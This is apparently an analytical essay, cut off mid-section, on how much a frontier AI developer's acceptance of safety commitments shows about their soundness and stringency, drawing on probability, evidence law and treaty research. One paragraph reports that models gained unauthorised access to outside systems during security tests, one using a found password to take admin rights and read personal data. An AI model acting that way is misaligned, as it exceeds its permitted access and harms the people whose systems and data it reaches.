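# What it shows when AI developers adopt safety proposals that would bind them, compared with adoption by regulators, beneficiaries and opponents

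## What the adoption of a safety proposal can be evidence of

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have accepted a series of rules meant to keep those models from doing serious harm. Many of the rules would restrict the companies themselves, requiring them to pay for tests, open their work to outsiders and, in the extreme case, hold back a product. Some observers conclude that such a rule must be right, since a company has agreed to it at its own expense, while others conclude that it must be too weak to constrain the company, which would otherwise have refused.

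People responded with both attitudes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short set of safety promises that US President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), quoted two professors at the same university who disagreed about it. Shri Narayanan thought the accord was intended to leave room for innovation while still regulating. Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the accord, called it only "a start". Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact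 is not enough*, objected that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

A party adopts a proposal by publicly accepting it. It may sign the proposal, write it into its own policy or, if it is a legislature, enact it. How strongly an adoption supports a conclusion depends on the conclusion and on who the adopter is.

### Developers, frameworks and commitments

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. For example, if a developer worries that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its framework would describe the tests for that ability, the result that counts as too dangerous, and the response, such as tighter security or a delayed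 release.

Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026. They differ in important details: how often the company tests, how much margin it leaves between a test result and the danger threshold, and whether its last resort is to pause development or delete the model's weights (the learned numbers the model needs to run).

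Most of this evidence comes from voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make and no authority enforces. A company that breaks one risks bad press and perhaps a less friendly government.

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises, including red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave). The companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same ground. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set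 thresholds. The list later grew to twenty companies, eight of which had published no framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California made frameworks a legal duty with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* identifies it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. Large frontier developers must write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters, and the state's Attorney General can enforce a civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The White House accord, which is also voluntary, followed a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53. In early December 2026 the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but with no deadline for the auditors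 to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### Four hypotheses

An adoption might support at least four hypotheses. The proposal may be sound, meaning that it would reduce the risk in question if the adopter carried it out. It may be stringent, meaning that it would require much that the adopter would not have done anyway. The adopter may be sincere, meaning that it intends to keep to the proposal even when doing so becomes expensive. The proposal may also be feasible, meaning that the adopter is able to carry it out and can afford to. People who argue about what an adoption shows often have different hypotheses in mind, so their claims may not contradict each other.

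A single adoption can make one of these more probable and another less probable. The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI signed, drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. OpenAI had run its own, the Preparedness Framework, since the year before. Its willingness to promise more of the same is some evidence that a framework is feasible, but also that the promise to publish one was not stringent, at least for OpenAI. The same promise required real work from a signatory with no framework, so how stringent a proposal is depends on who adopts it. The 2026 accord can be read similarly, since the Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had promised them before.

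It is hard to judge from a promise's wording how much it demands. In 2023 the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights and to treat them as core intellectual property. A study summarised in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that the companies showed the least commitment to weight security and the most to labelling AI-made content. This is surprising, because any business has commercial reasons to guard its core intellectual property, and the promise reads like a sound measure that the companies would have taken anyway. Their signatures don't show whether the promise demanded more than its wording suggests, whether the companies were not very sincere about it, or whether they did more than they were willing to disclose.

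A sincere commitment can also do little good. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the 2023 commitments did not make explicit how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A sincere company could therefore test a model, find a danger, publish the finding and release the model without breaking its word. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, which would close much of that gap if they kept the promise. But the promise prevents a release only once a model crosses a threshold, which may be years after the signing, and until then it is hard to tell sincere signatories from insincere ones.

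Soundness is the hypothesis that most people care about, but a company's signature is less direct evidence for it than for the other hypotheses. Under the accord, an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's internal controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Even if the company is sincere, the audit is feasible, and no company would have paid for it unprompted, the audit reduces the risk only if the controls address the right dangers.

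### Why people use adoption as a proxy

Who adopts a safety proposal would matter much less as evidence if people could see whether the proposal worked. In most industries they eventually can. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led directly to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. He adds that if the collapse had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to write the law. Some of the risks in the frameworks are of roughly that kind, so people cannot safely run the decisive test of a proposal meant to address them.

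The opposite outcome is hardly more informative. Ten years without a catastrophe is about what one would expect whether the frameworks worked, the danger was never there, or the companies were lucky.

Reading the proposals closely, the obvious alternative, helps less than one might hope. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They found many commitments so vague that a reader can hardly predict what a company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept the commitment.

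A signature is public and dated. When the Seoul commitments came out, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* included many approving statements from signatories and outside experts, before most of the promised frameworks existed. Some of the approval was conditional. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

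Wildeford argues that when companies follow a safety practice voluntarily, they show legislators that a rule is workable and will not backfire. This argument is fair where companies have actually carried out the practice, but a company can sign on to one without ever having tried it. He also notes that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a safety practice can become part of the legal standard of care partly because companies adopted it.

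### Who gives something up and who gains

The constrained party is whoever would have to give something up if the proposal were carried out. The beneficiary is whoever gains power, money, credit or advantage from its adoption. Under the 2026 accord, the developers are constrained because they must pay auditors, staff an internal checking team and answer to a committee of their own board. Audit firms stand to gain clients. The administration gains credit, which Sacks soon claimed for it by attributing the companies' conduct to Trump's leadership.

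A party can be both constrained by a proposal and helped by it, and the signatories of the accord probably are. They signed at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI, after voters of both parties had opposed their data centres. Public trust is worth money to them. Basu quotes Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia and signed for it, as saying "Safety is how trust is earned." In Seoul, too, the companies that already had frameworks accepted a constraint, but they also saw competitors promise to take on a burden they already carried. One therefore has to weigh what a company gives up against what it gets before treating it as the constrained party.

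### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives a way to say how much an adoption should move an observer. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the adoption if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(adoption | sound) ÷ P(adoption | not sound)

Suppose an observer gives a proposal a 50% chance of being sound before hearing what any company thinks of it. The observer also believes that a developer has a 60% chance of adopting the proposal if it is sound and a 20% chance if it is not. Adoption is therefore three times as likely if the proposal is sound. If the developer adopts it, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

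Counting gives the same answer. Out of 400 such proposals, half of them sound, the developer adopts 120 of the 200 sound ones and 40 of the 200 unsound ones. Of the 160 it adopts, 120 are sound, which is 75%.

The ratio depends only on how much more likely the developer is to sign a sound proposal than an unsound one. A developer that signs 90% of sound proposals and 90% of unsound ones has a ratio of 1, so its signature should not change anyone's estimate. The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial estimate. With the same ratio of 3, an observer who gave the proposal only a 10% chance of being sound would raise that to 25% and still think it probably unsound.

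Each hypothesis has its own ratio, even for the same adoption. Divide the 400 proposals again, this time by stringency as well, and call a proposal lax if it asks for little that the developer would not do anyway. The numbers are invented, but they agree with the ones above:

| Kind of proposal | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and stringent | 100 | 30 |
| Sound and lax | 100 | 90 |
| Unsound and stringent | 100 | 10 |
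| Unsound and lax | 100 | 30 |

The developer still adopts 120 of the 200 sound proposals and 40 of the 200 unsound ones, but it now adopts only 40 of the 200 stringent proposals and 120 of the 200 lax ones. The ratio for stringency is therefore one third, and learning that a proposal was adopted lowers the probability that it is stringent from 50% to 25%.

With these numbers, the observer who took the company's acceptance as a sign that the rule was right would be correct three times in four, and so would the one who took it as a sign that the rule was toothless. But an adopted rule is less likely than a proposed one to be both sound and stringent, the kind that would change what the company does for the better. Such rules made up 25% of the proposals but just under 19% of the adopted ones (30 out of 160).

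The accord's six signatures are stronger evidence than one, but probably not by much, because the companies did not decide independently. They signed the same text on the same day, at the invitation of the same president, and each had reason to avoid being the one that refused. If they had decided independently and each had a ratio of 3, the ratios would multiply to 729, which would raise an even chance that the proposal was sound to near certainty.

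The ratio also depends on who adopts the proposal. An audit firm that expects new clients would very likely endorse compulsory audits whether or not audits make AI safer. If the probability of endorsement is 90% when audits make AI safer and 85% when they don't, the ratio is about 1.06, and an observer who started out 50% confident that audits make AI safer should move to a little over 51%.

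## Statements against interest: why acceptance by the constrained party may count for more

Unlike an audit firm, a developer would have to pay for compulsory audits, so many people give its endorsement of them more weight. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People mostly say what serves their interests.
2. Accepting this proposal does not serve the speaker's interests.
3. So the likeliest explanation is that the speaker believes the proposal is right.

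A statement against interest is evidence of what the speaker believes, and a sincere speaker can be wrong. A developer knows its own models better than almost anyone, but it may still misjudge which precautions would work. Suppose a company accepts only proposals it believes are sound, and judges both sound and unsound ones correctly 70% of the time. It is then about 2.3 times (70 ÷ 30) as likely to accept a sound proposal as an unsound one. That ratio stays the same however much the company gives up by accepting.

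The acceptance may also have other explanations. The proposal may place little burden on the company, or benefit it in ways that outsiders overlook. The company may not have understood what it was agreeing to, or may have had no real chance to refuse.

### The rule in court

American courts have long had to decide how far to trust this reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts, because the speaker took no oath and the other side cannot cross-examine them. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception in paragraph (b)(3) for statements against interest by speakers who are unavailable to testify. A court may admit such a statement if a reasonable person would have made it only when they believed it, because it was so contrary to their financial or property interests,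 so damaging to a legal claim of theirs, or so likely to expose them to civil or criminal liability. When a party offers the statement in a criminal case because it exposes the speaker to criminal liability, corroborating circumstances must also support it.

The Supreme Court set the main limit on the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to a man named Williamson and that he was to leave them in a dumpster that night. When the agent began to arrange a delivery under police watch, Harris admitted that the dumpster story was false. He said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car and had seen the search. Harris later refused to testify, so the trial court let the agent repeat what Harris had told him, and the jury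 convicted Williamson.

The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Harris had certainly incriminated himself by admitting he knew about the cocaine, which gave up his only real defence. But he lost little by naming Williamson, and may have hoped for a shorter sentence, because courts often treat small participants more leniently than leaders. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," and the Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that themselves damage the speaker, because the rest of a confession gains no credibility from being next to them.

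The justices disagreed about how much of Harris's confession could pass this test. Justice Kennedy, with two others, feared that the majority's reading would leave the exception with little effect. Justice Ginsburg, with three others, would have excluded the whole confession. She pointed out that the police had caught Harris with the drugs, so his admissions added little to the case against him, and that he had made them while trying to shift the blame.

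Both points also apply to companies. A developer might announce, "Our models could become dangerous, so we will pay for outside testing, as only responsible companies like ours do." The promise to pay may be against its interest, but the comparison with its competitors is advertising and deserves no more belief than other advertising. A company that admits to an accident after newspapers have reported it is in roughly Harris's position, because it has little left to lose by admitting it.

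### Advice from a biased adviser

Political scientists have modelled a similar problem, in which a decision maker depends on advisers with known leanings. In *The value of biased information* (1985), Calvert assumed that the decision maker maximises utility and that the adviser knows more but passes on only a simple recommendation. He showed that a decision maker who already favours one option can do better with an adviser who also favours it than with a neutral one.

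An invented example shows why. A minister has to choose between policies A and B. She knows that B is worth 20 points. A could be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, so she expects 50 and leans towards A. A neutral adviser, who knows what A is worth, recommends it if it is worth more than 50 and otherwise advises against it. If he advises against it, she learns that A is worth between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. That is still more than B is worth, so she chooses A whatever he advises.

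Now suppose her adviser likes A so much that he recommends it unless it is worth less than 20. If even he advises against A, she can expect it to be worth only 10, so she switches to B. She switches one time in five, and each switch gains her 10 points on average. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to harm that a neutral adviser's recommendation would not have revealed.

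The best person to ask depends partly on what one already thinks. A legislator who leans against restricting AI companies should pay attention if the companies ask for a restriction. One who already favours it might learn more by asking its keenest supporters whether they have doubts. Calvert found that under some reasonable conditions a rational person should seek out sources that share their leaning, though people usually regard this habit as a failing.

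All of this requires the decision maker to know about the bias. If the minister thought the second adviser was neutral, she would take his rejection to mean "worth 25 on average" and make the mistake of staying with A, which he could have helped her avoid.

### Why a hawk can sell peace

Political leaders sometimes carry out policies they built their careers on opposing. Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist in the 1950s and 1960s, opened relations with communist China. Menachem Begin opposed trading land for peace for ten years, then as Israel's prime minister returned the whole Sinai peninsula to Egypt. *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1995) explains such reversals by what voters can infer from them. A government knows more than voters do about whether circumstances call for a policy, but voters may suspect it of acting out of ideology. They have less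 reason to suspect this of a hawk who proposes peace.

In the model, the policy a party wants is the sum of its usual position, a private shift caused by politics inside the party, and a change in circumstances that affects what everyone should want. Voters know the usual position and see the proposal, but cannot observe the other two terms. If one simplifies the model by supposing that a government proposes exactly what it wants, without an eye to the next election, the voters' best estimate is:

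estimated change in circumstances = *k* × (proposal − usual position)

Here *k* is the share of the unpredictable variation in the party's proposals that comes from circumstances rather than internal politics. Suppose *k* is one half, and that in normal circumstances the hawks would give up 10% of a disputed territory, the doves 60% and the median voter 30%. The government now proposes to give up 50%. If the hawks are in government, the proposal is 40 points above their usual position, so voters infer that circumstances justify giving up 20 points more than normal. The median voter now wants to give up 50% and supports the plan. If the doves are in government, the proposal is 10 points below their usual position, so voters infer that circumstances justify giving up 5 points less than normal. The median voter then wants to give up only 25%, and thinks the plan gives up twice as much as it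 should.

Cukierman and Tommasi found that right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, while left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme right-wing ones. Their model therefore does not imply that an unlikely messenger is always best. Such reversals are also more likely when the change is large and rare, when it needs majority support, and when its results lie far in the future. The last two conditions fit AI safety rules fairly well, since legislators usually need public support for a rule and may wait years to learn whether it worked.

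But a company can also reverse itself for reasons that have nothing to do with danger, such as a new chief executive or pressure from investors. The more common such shifts are, the smaller *k* is and the less an observer should infer from the reversal. Acting out of character can also serve a politician's own interest. The published version of *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) identifies conditions under which a governing party improves its electoral prospects by proposing a policy less typical of it. A hawk who makes peace may therefore be acting in his own interest, and so may a technology company that has always fought regulation and then endorses a rule.

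### Acceptances and refusals compared

The likelihood ratio provides a way to compare the two kinds of adopter. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer gives a proposal a 50% chance of being sound. The constrained party would accept it 30% of the time if it is sound and 5% of the time if it is not. The beneficiary would accept it 95% of the time if it is sound and 80% of the time if it is not.

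| Response | If sound | If unsound | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the proposal is sound, after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained party accepts | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Beneficiary accepts | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Constrained party refuses | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |
| Beneficiary refuses | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |

Of 200 proposals, half of them sound, the constrained party accepts 35, of which 30 are sound. It refuses the other 165, of which 70 are sound. Because it refuses most proposals, its refusal should barely change an observer's view. An AI company's opposition to a bill that would cost it money is therefore only slight evidence that the bill is bad. The beneficiary refuses just 25 proposals, of which only 5 are sound, so its refusal is stronger evidence. If an audit firm opposed compulsory audits, legislators would have good reason to find out why.

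The constrained party's acceptance is informative but rare. An observer who called all the proposals it accepted sound and all those it refused unsound would judge 125 of the 200 correctly, or 62.5%. Using the beneficiary's responses in the same way would give 115 correct judgments, or 57.5%. The constrained party is the better guide, but by less than one might expect from the 86%.

The 86% also depends heavily on how often the constrained party accepts unsound proposals. If that rate is 10% instead of 5%, the ratio falls from 6 to 3 and the probability to 75%. If it is 15%, the ratio is 2 and the probability 67%. Nobody knows this rate for AI companies to within a few percentage points. A ratio of 6 is also hard to reach, because a company that accepted only proposals it believed in would have to judge them correctly six times in seven.

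### What persuades people

Experiments have shown that audiences respond to statements against interest. The communication researchers Benoit and Kennedy studied what rhetoricians call reluctant testimony, meaning evidence from someone whose interests it hurts. In their example, from a 1996 presidential debate, Bill Clinton attacked Bob Dole's tax plan by quoting Senator Al D'Amato, the co-chair of Dole's campaign. Benoit and Kennedy compared reluctant sources with biased and objective ones and found that reluctant sources were more persuasive than biased ones. People trusted biased sources less and had more unfavourable thoughts in response to them. Reluctant and objective sources did not differ significantly.

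Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Shot by the Messenger*, tested costly political messages on 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each student watched an edited news video about domestic spying and read a web report on the Iraq war. The reports came in eight versions, which varied whether Democratic or Republican members of Congress were speaking, whether they praised or criticised President George W. Bush, a Republican, and whether the reports were labelled CNN or Fox News. The students then rated how Bush was handling national security.

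Among independents, who had no party loyalty to affect their response, messages that went against the speaker's political interest made a difference. Their probability of disapproving of Bush was about 14 percentage points lower after Democratic praise than after Republican criticism. There was no significant difference between Republican praise and Democratic criticism, which did not go against the speaker's interest. The pattern was similar for networks. Students who saw praise of Bush on a network they considered liberal had a 47% chance of disapproving of him, compared with 77% for those who saw criticism on a network they considered conservative. When the message suited the network's perceived leaning, the difference between praise and criticism was small and not significant.

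Party loyalty could matter even more than whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. Republican students were nearly 22 percentage points less likely to disapprove of Bush when Republicans praised him than when Republicans criticized him, although the speakers gave up nothing by praising him. The study also had no control group that saw no messages, and its participants were students, most of whom already disapproved of Bush.

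Results like these measure persuasion, and a message can persuade people without being good evidence. Baum and Groeling, for example, found so little real Democratic praise of Bush that their materials took some Democrats' remarks out of context and attributed a Republican senator's compliments to a Democrat. The students were therefore responding in part to a concession that nobody had made. Anyone who can fake reluctance can presumably get the same effect, and a company that complains loudly about a rule before accepting it might produce that effect unintentionally.

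Robertson (2011), in *Biased advice*, concluded that laypeople are poor at judging when they need a disinterested opinion, and that access to an unbiased adviser improved their decisions more than anything else did. Telling them about an adviser's conflict of interest helped when an unbiased adviser was also available. For AI safety, this suggests that a competent outside assessment of a proposal would be more useful than trying to interpret a company's acceptance of it. Acceptance is most useful as evidence when no such assessment exists.

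### Three conditions and a hard case

An acceptance should count as a statement against interest only if the proposal is contrary to the speaker's interests, the speaker knows what they will lose by accepting it, and the speaker could have refused. The Supreme Court's test depends on similar facts. Under that test, the remark "Sam and I went to Joe's house" is against the speaker's interest only if a reasonable speaker would realise that it links them to a conspiracy. Many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had not yet written the frameworks they were promising, so they can have had only a rough idea of what they would lose. The companies that signed the White House accord could have refused, but they would have had to do so in front of the president.

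Anthropic's prospectus is harder to classify. The company published it on 26 October 2026 to describe itself to investors before first selling them shares in an initial public offering (IPO). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Such a warning is a very damaging thing to tell a buyer about one's product, so a reader might well conclude that Anthropic believes it.

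The company acted deliberately. Weeks earlier, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had named the law firm working on the offering and raised the question of how its lawyers would phrase such a risk.

It is less clear whether Anthropic could have kept quiet, because US law requires companies to tell investors about the risks they face. It had some freedom in how to describe them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that no company in modern history had gone so far in warning of existential risks. That includes SpaceX, which also builds frontier models and had gone public in June. But Anthropic had less freedom than most, because Amodei, its chief executive, had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Leaving that danger out of the prospectus would have helped any shareholder who later wanted to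 sue, and including it told investors little they had not already heard from him.

It is also doubtful that the warning was against Anthropic's interests. Shareholders who lose money would struggle to claim that the company hid a danger it had disclosed. And as Ortutay noted, the company courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. The website The State of AI argued that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence, as a way of standing out from competitors, whereas a risk factor is a legal representation for which it is liable. That liability is a fair reason to take the prospectus more seriously than an interview, but it also encourages companies to warn about dangers they half believe in, because they are more likely to be sued over a risk they left out than over one they exaggerated.

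Investors bought the shares despite the warning. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and began trading on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported the first day's gain. The warning may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without it. The first-day gain is especially weak evidence that it had no effect, because the warning was already in a draft that leaked in September, as Basu reported, and the offer price probably took it into account.

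The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the warning was as stark as the headlines suggested. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic damaged itself less than it seemed to. But the softening is a small sign that the company thought the subject could hurt it, since it would have had no reason to tone down a warning it expected to help sell shares.

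Suppose a company convinced of the danger would print such a warning 95% of the time, and an unconvinced company with the same lawyers and reputation would print it 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so an observer who began with a 50% chance that Anthropic's leaders believe the warning should move to 58%. Even that change concerns the danger, and is weak evidence of whether any particular safety rule would reduce it.

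Other parts of the prospectus are better evidence, and the approach in *Williamson* helps to identify them. The founders' statement that they started Anthropic in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers is self-serving, and the frightening pages around it don't make it more credible. The admissions that would worry a customer are more specific. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The account of the break-ins deserves some extra credence because it is against the company's interest, but the reassurance needs separate evidence.

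## Selection by low cost: why acceptance may show that a proposal asks little

Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins is believable because anyone can see that it hurts the company. It is much harder for outsiders to see what a company gives up by accepting most safety rules. A company may accept a rule because doing so requires it to give up almost nothing.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a company accepts a proposal whenever its gains from accepting at least cover the cost:

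accept if *R* + *V* ≥ *C*

Here *R* is what the company gains in reputation, *V* is the value it places on the added safety, and *C* is the cost of complying. *C* includes only the cost of things the company would not have done anyway. If a rule requires tests that the company already runs, *C* is close to zero, however expensive the tests are.

Suppose *R* and *V* together are worth $10 million to a company. It would accept a reporting rule that costs $2 million and an audit that costs $9 million, but refuse a rule that would delay a product and cost it $500 million in sales. Someone who looked only at the rules the company had accepted would find none that cost more than $10 million. This could happen even if the company cares a good deal about safety, because it may still refuse rules above some cost.

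Outsiders seldom know any of these amounts, so for them an acceptance only makes some costs more likely than others. Suppose that a proposal is equally likely to be weak, medium or strong, depending on how much it would make the company do, and that the company accepts 90% of weak proposals, 40% of medium ones and 5% of strong ones. These rates are invented. Out of 600 proposals, the results would be:

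| Kind of proposal | Proposals | Accepted | Share of all accepted | Share of all refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 | 180 | 67% | 6% |
| Medium | 200 | 80 | 30% | 36% |
| Strong | 200 | 10 | 4% | 58% |

An observer who hears only that the company accepted a proposal should raise the probability that it is weak from one third to two thirds, and lower the probability that it is strong from one third to about 4%. The exact figures depend on the invented rates, but the probabilities shift in the same direction as long as the company accepts weak proposals more often than strong ones. Even if it accepted 20% of the strong proposals, they would make up only 13% of those accepted.

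Assuming that all three kinds are equally common probably overstates the share of strong proposals. People who draft rules know roughly what companies will refuse, and many of them would rather propose a modest rule than have a stronger one rejected. If 60% of proposals are weak, 30% medium and 10% strong, then 81% of the accepted ones are weak and less than 1% are strong.

### Treaties that states would have kept anyway

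Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties. By the early 1990s several scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish cheating, and some concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but did not accept the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign and may mostly choose those that require little of them.

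They illustrated this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either place. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, which a count of mistakes would not reveal.

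For treaties, the counterpart of musical difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their model of two countries with 100% tariffs shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Both countries gain if they both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The treaty survives only if a cheater expects to lose more from the other side's retaliation than it gains by cheating, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. The deepest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37%, and it requires retaliation that never ends. If states signed only shallow treaties, there would therefore be good compliance with little enforcement,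 which is what the scholars had observed.

Several agreements fit this account. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Countries made most of the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before ratifying it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, required a lot of its signatories, and they broke it repeatedly. The United States, for example, built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000.

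The treaties that ended the Cold War are a problem for the theory, because they made deep cuts in missiles and warheads with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have made many of those cuts anyway. They may be right, but their reply shows a weakness in the whole approach. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a determined critic can claim that almost any treaty states have kept was shallow.

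### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

A 2005 exchange in the *American Political Science Review* used statistics to try to settle a case of this kind. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries restricted payments in 76% of the years when they had not made this promise and 26% of the years when they had.

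Much of that gap could come from differences between the countries. In a 2000 article, Beth Simmons tried to account for these by controlling for economic conditions, and estimated that the promise made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, doubted that this was enough. She found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. This fits the IMF's procedure, since its staff generally encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions.

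Some causes of signing are also hard to measure, such as a government's devotion to free markets. Von Stein therefore estimated a country's chance of signing together with its chance of restricting payments, and let the unmeasured causes of the two be correlated. With this adjustment, signing made a country 13 points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect the standard method had found, depending on the year. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, because qualifying was hard enough that most countries that did so were inclined to comply.

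Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select governments that would comply anyway and constrain those that sign. A government that signs in good faith may later face an unforeseen crisis, and the risk to its reputation then gives it a reason to comply. Governments may also lift restrictions early because they are preparing to sign, in which case some of the improvement before signing is an effect of the treaty.

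They also found that von Stein's model included a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, so its estimates would not converge on the true values even with unlimited data. When they removed the adjustment for selection and left the rest of her model unchanged, the estimated effect for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from about 13 points to 16. Most of the drop from the original 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how she accounted for the passage of time.

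Simmons and Hopkins then tried a different method, pairing between 42 and 47 of the signatories with non-signatories that had a very similar record of restrictions and similar economies. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points. That is good evidence of some effect, but the interval is so wide that the effect could be slight or very large. Pairing also accounts only for differences that somebody has measured. Simmons and Hopkins used openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade agreement and level of democracy to stand in for political will, but a government's real intentions could differ from what these measures suggest.

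So the effect of signing remains uncertain, but both sides accept that countries which sign already differed from those which don't. This difference matters most for using signatures as evidence, because a signature can be a good predictor of a country's conduct without having changed it.

AI commitments may not even predict conduct as well as Article VIII did. The IMF usually looked at what a country had already done before encouraging it to sign. The Seoul signatories could sign first and write their safety frameworks later, and not all of them had done so by late 2025.

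### Which AI rules the companies accepted

If AI companies accept safety proposals because they are easy to comply with, they should support rules that require little and oppose those that require more. Their positions on five measures since 2024 mostly fit this pattern.

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models publish safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. ThePrint reported in August 2024 that Google and Meta had written to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, with their concerns, and that OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

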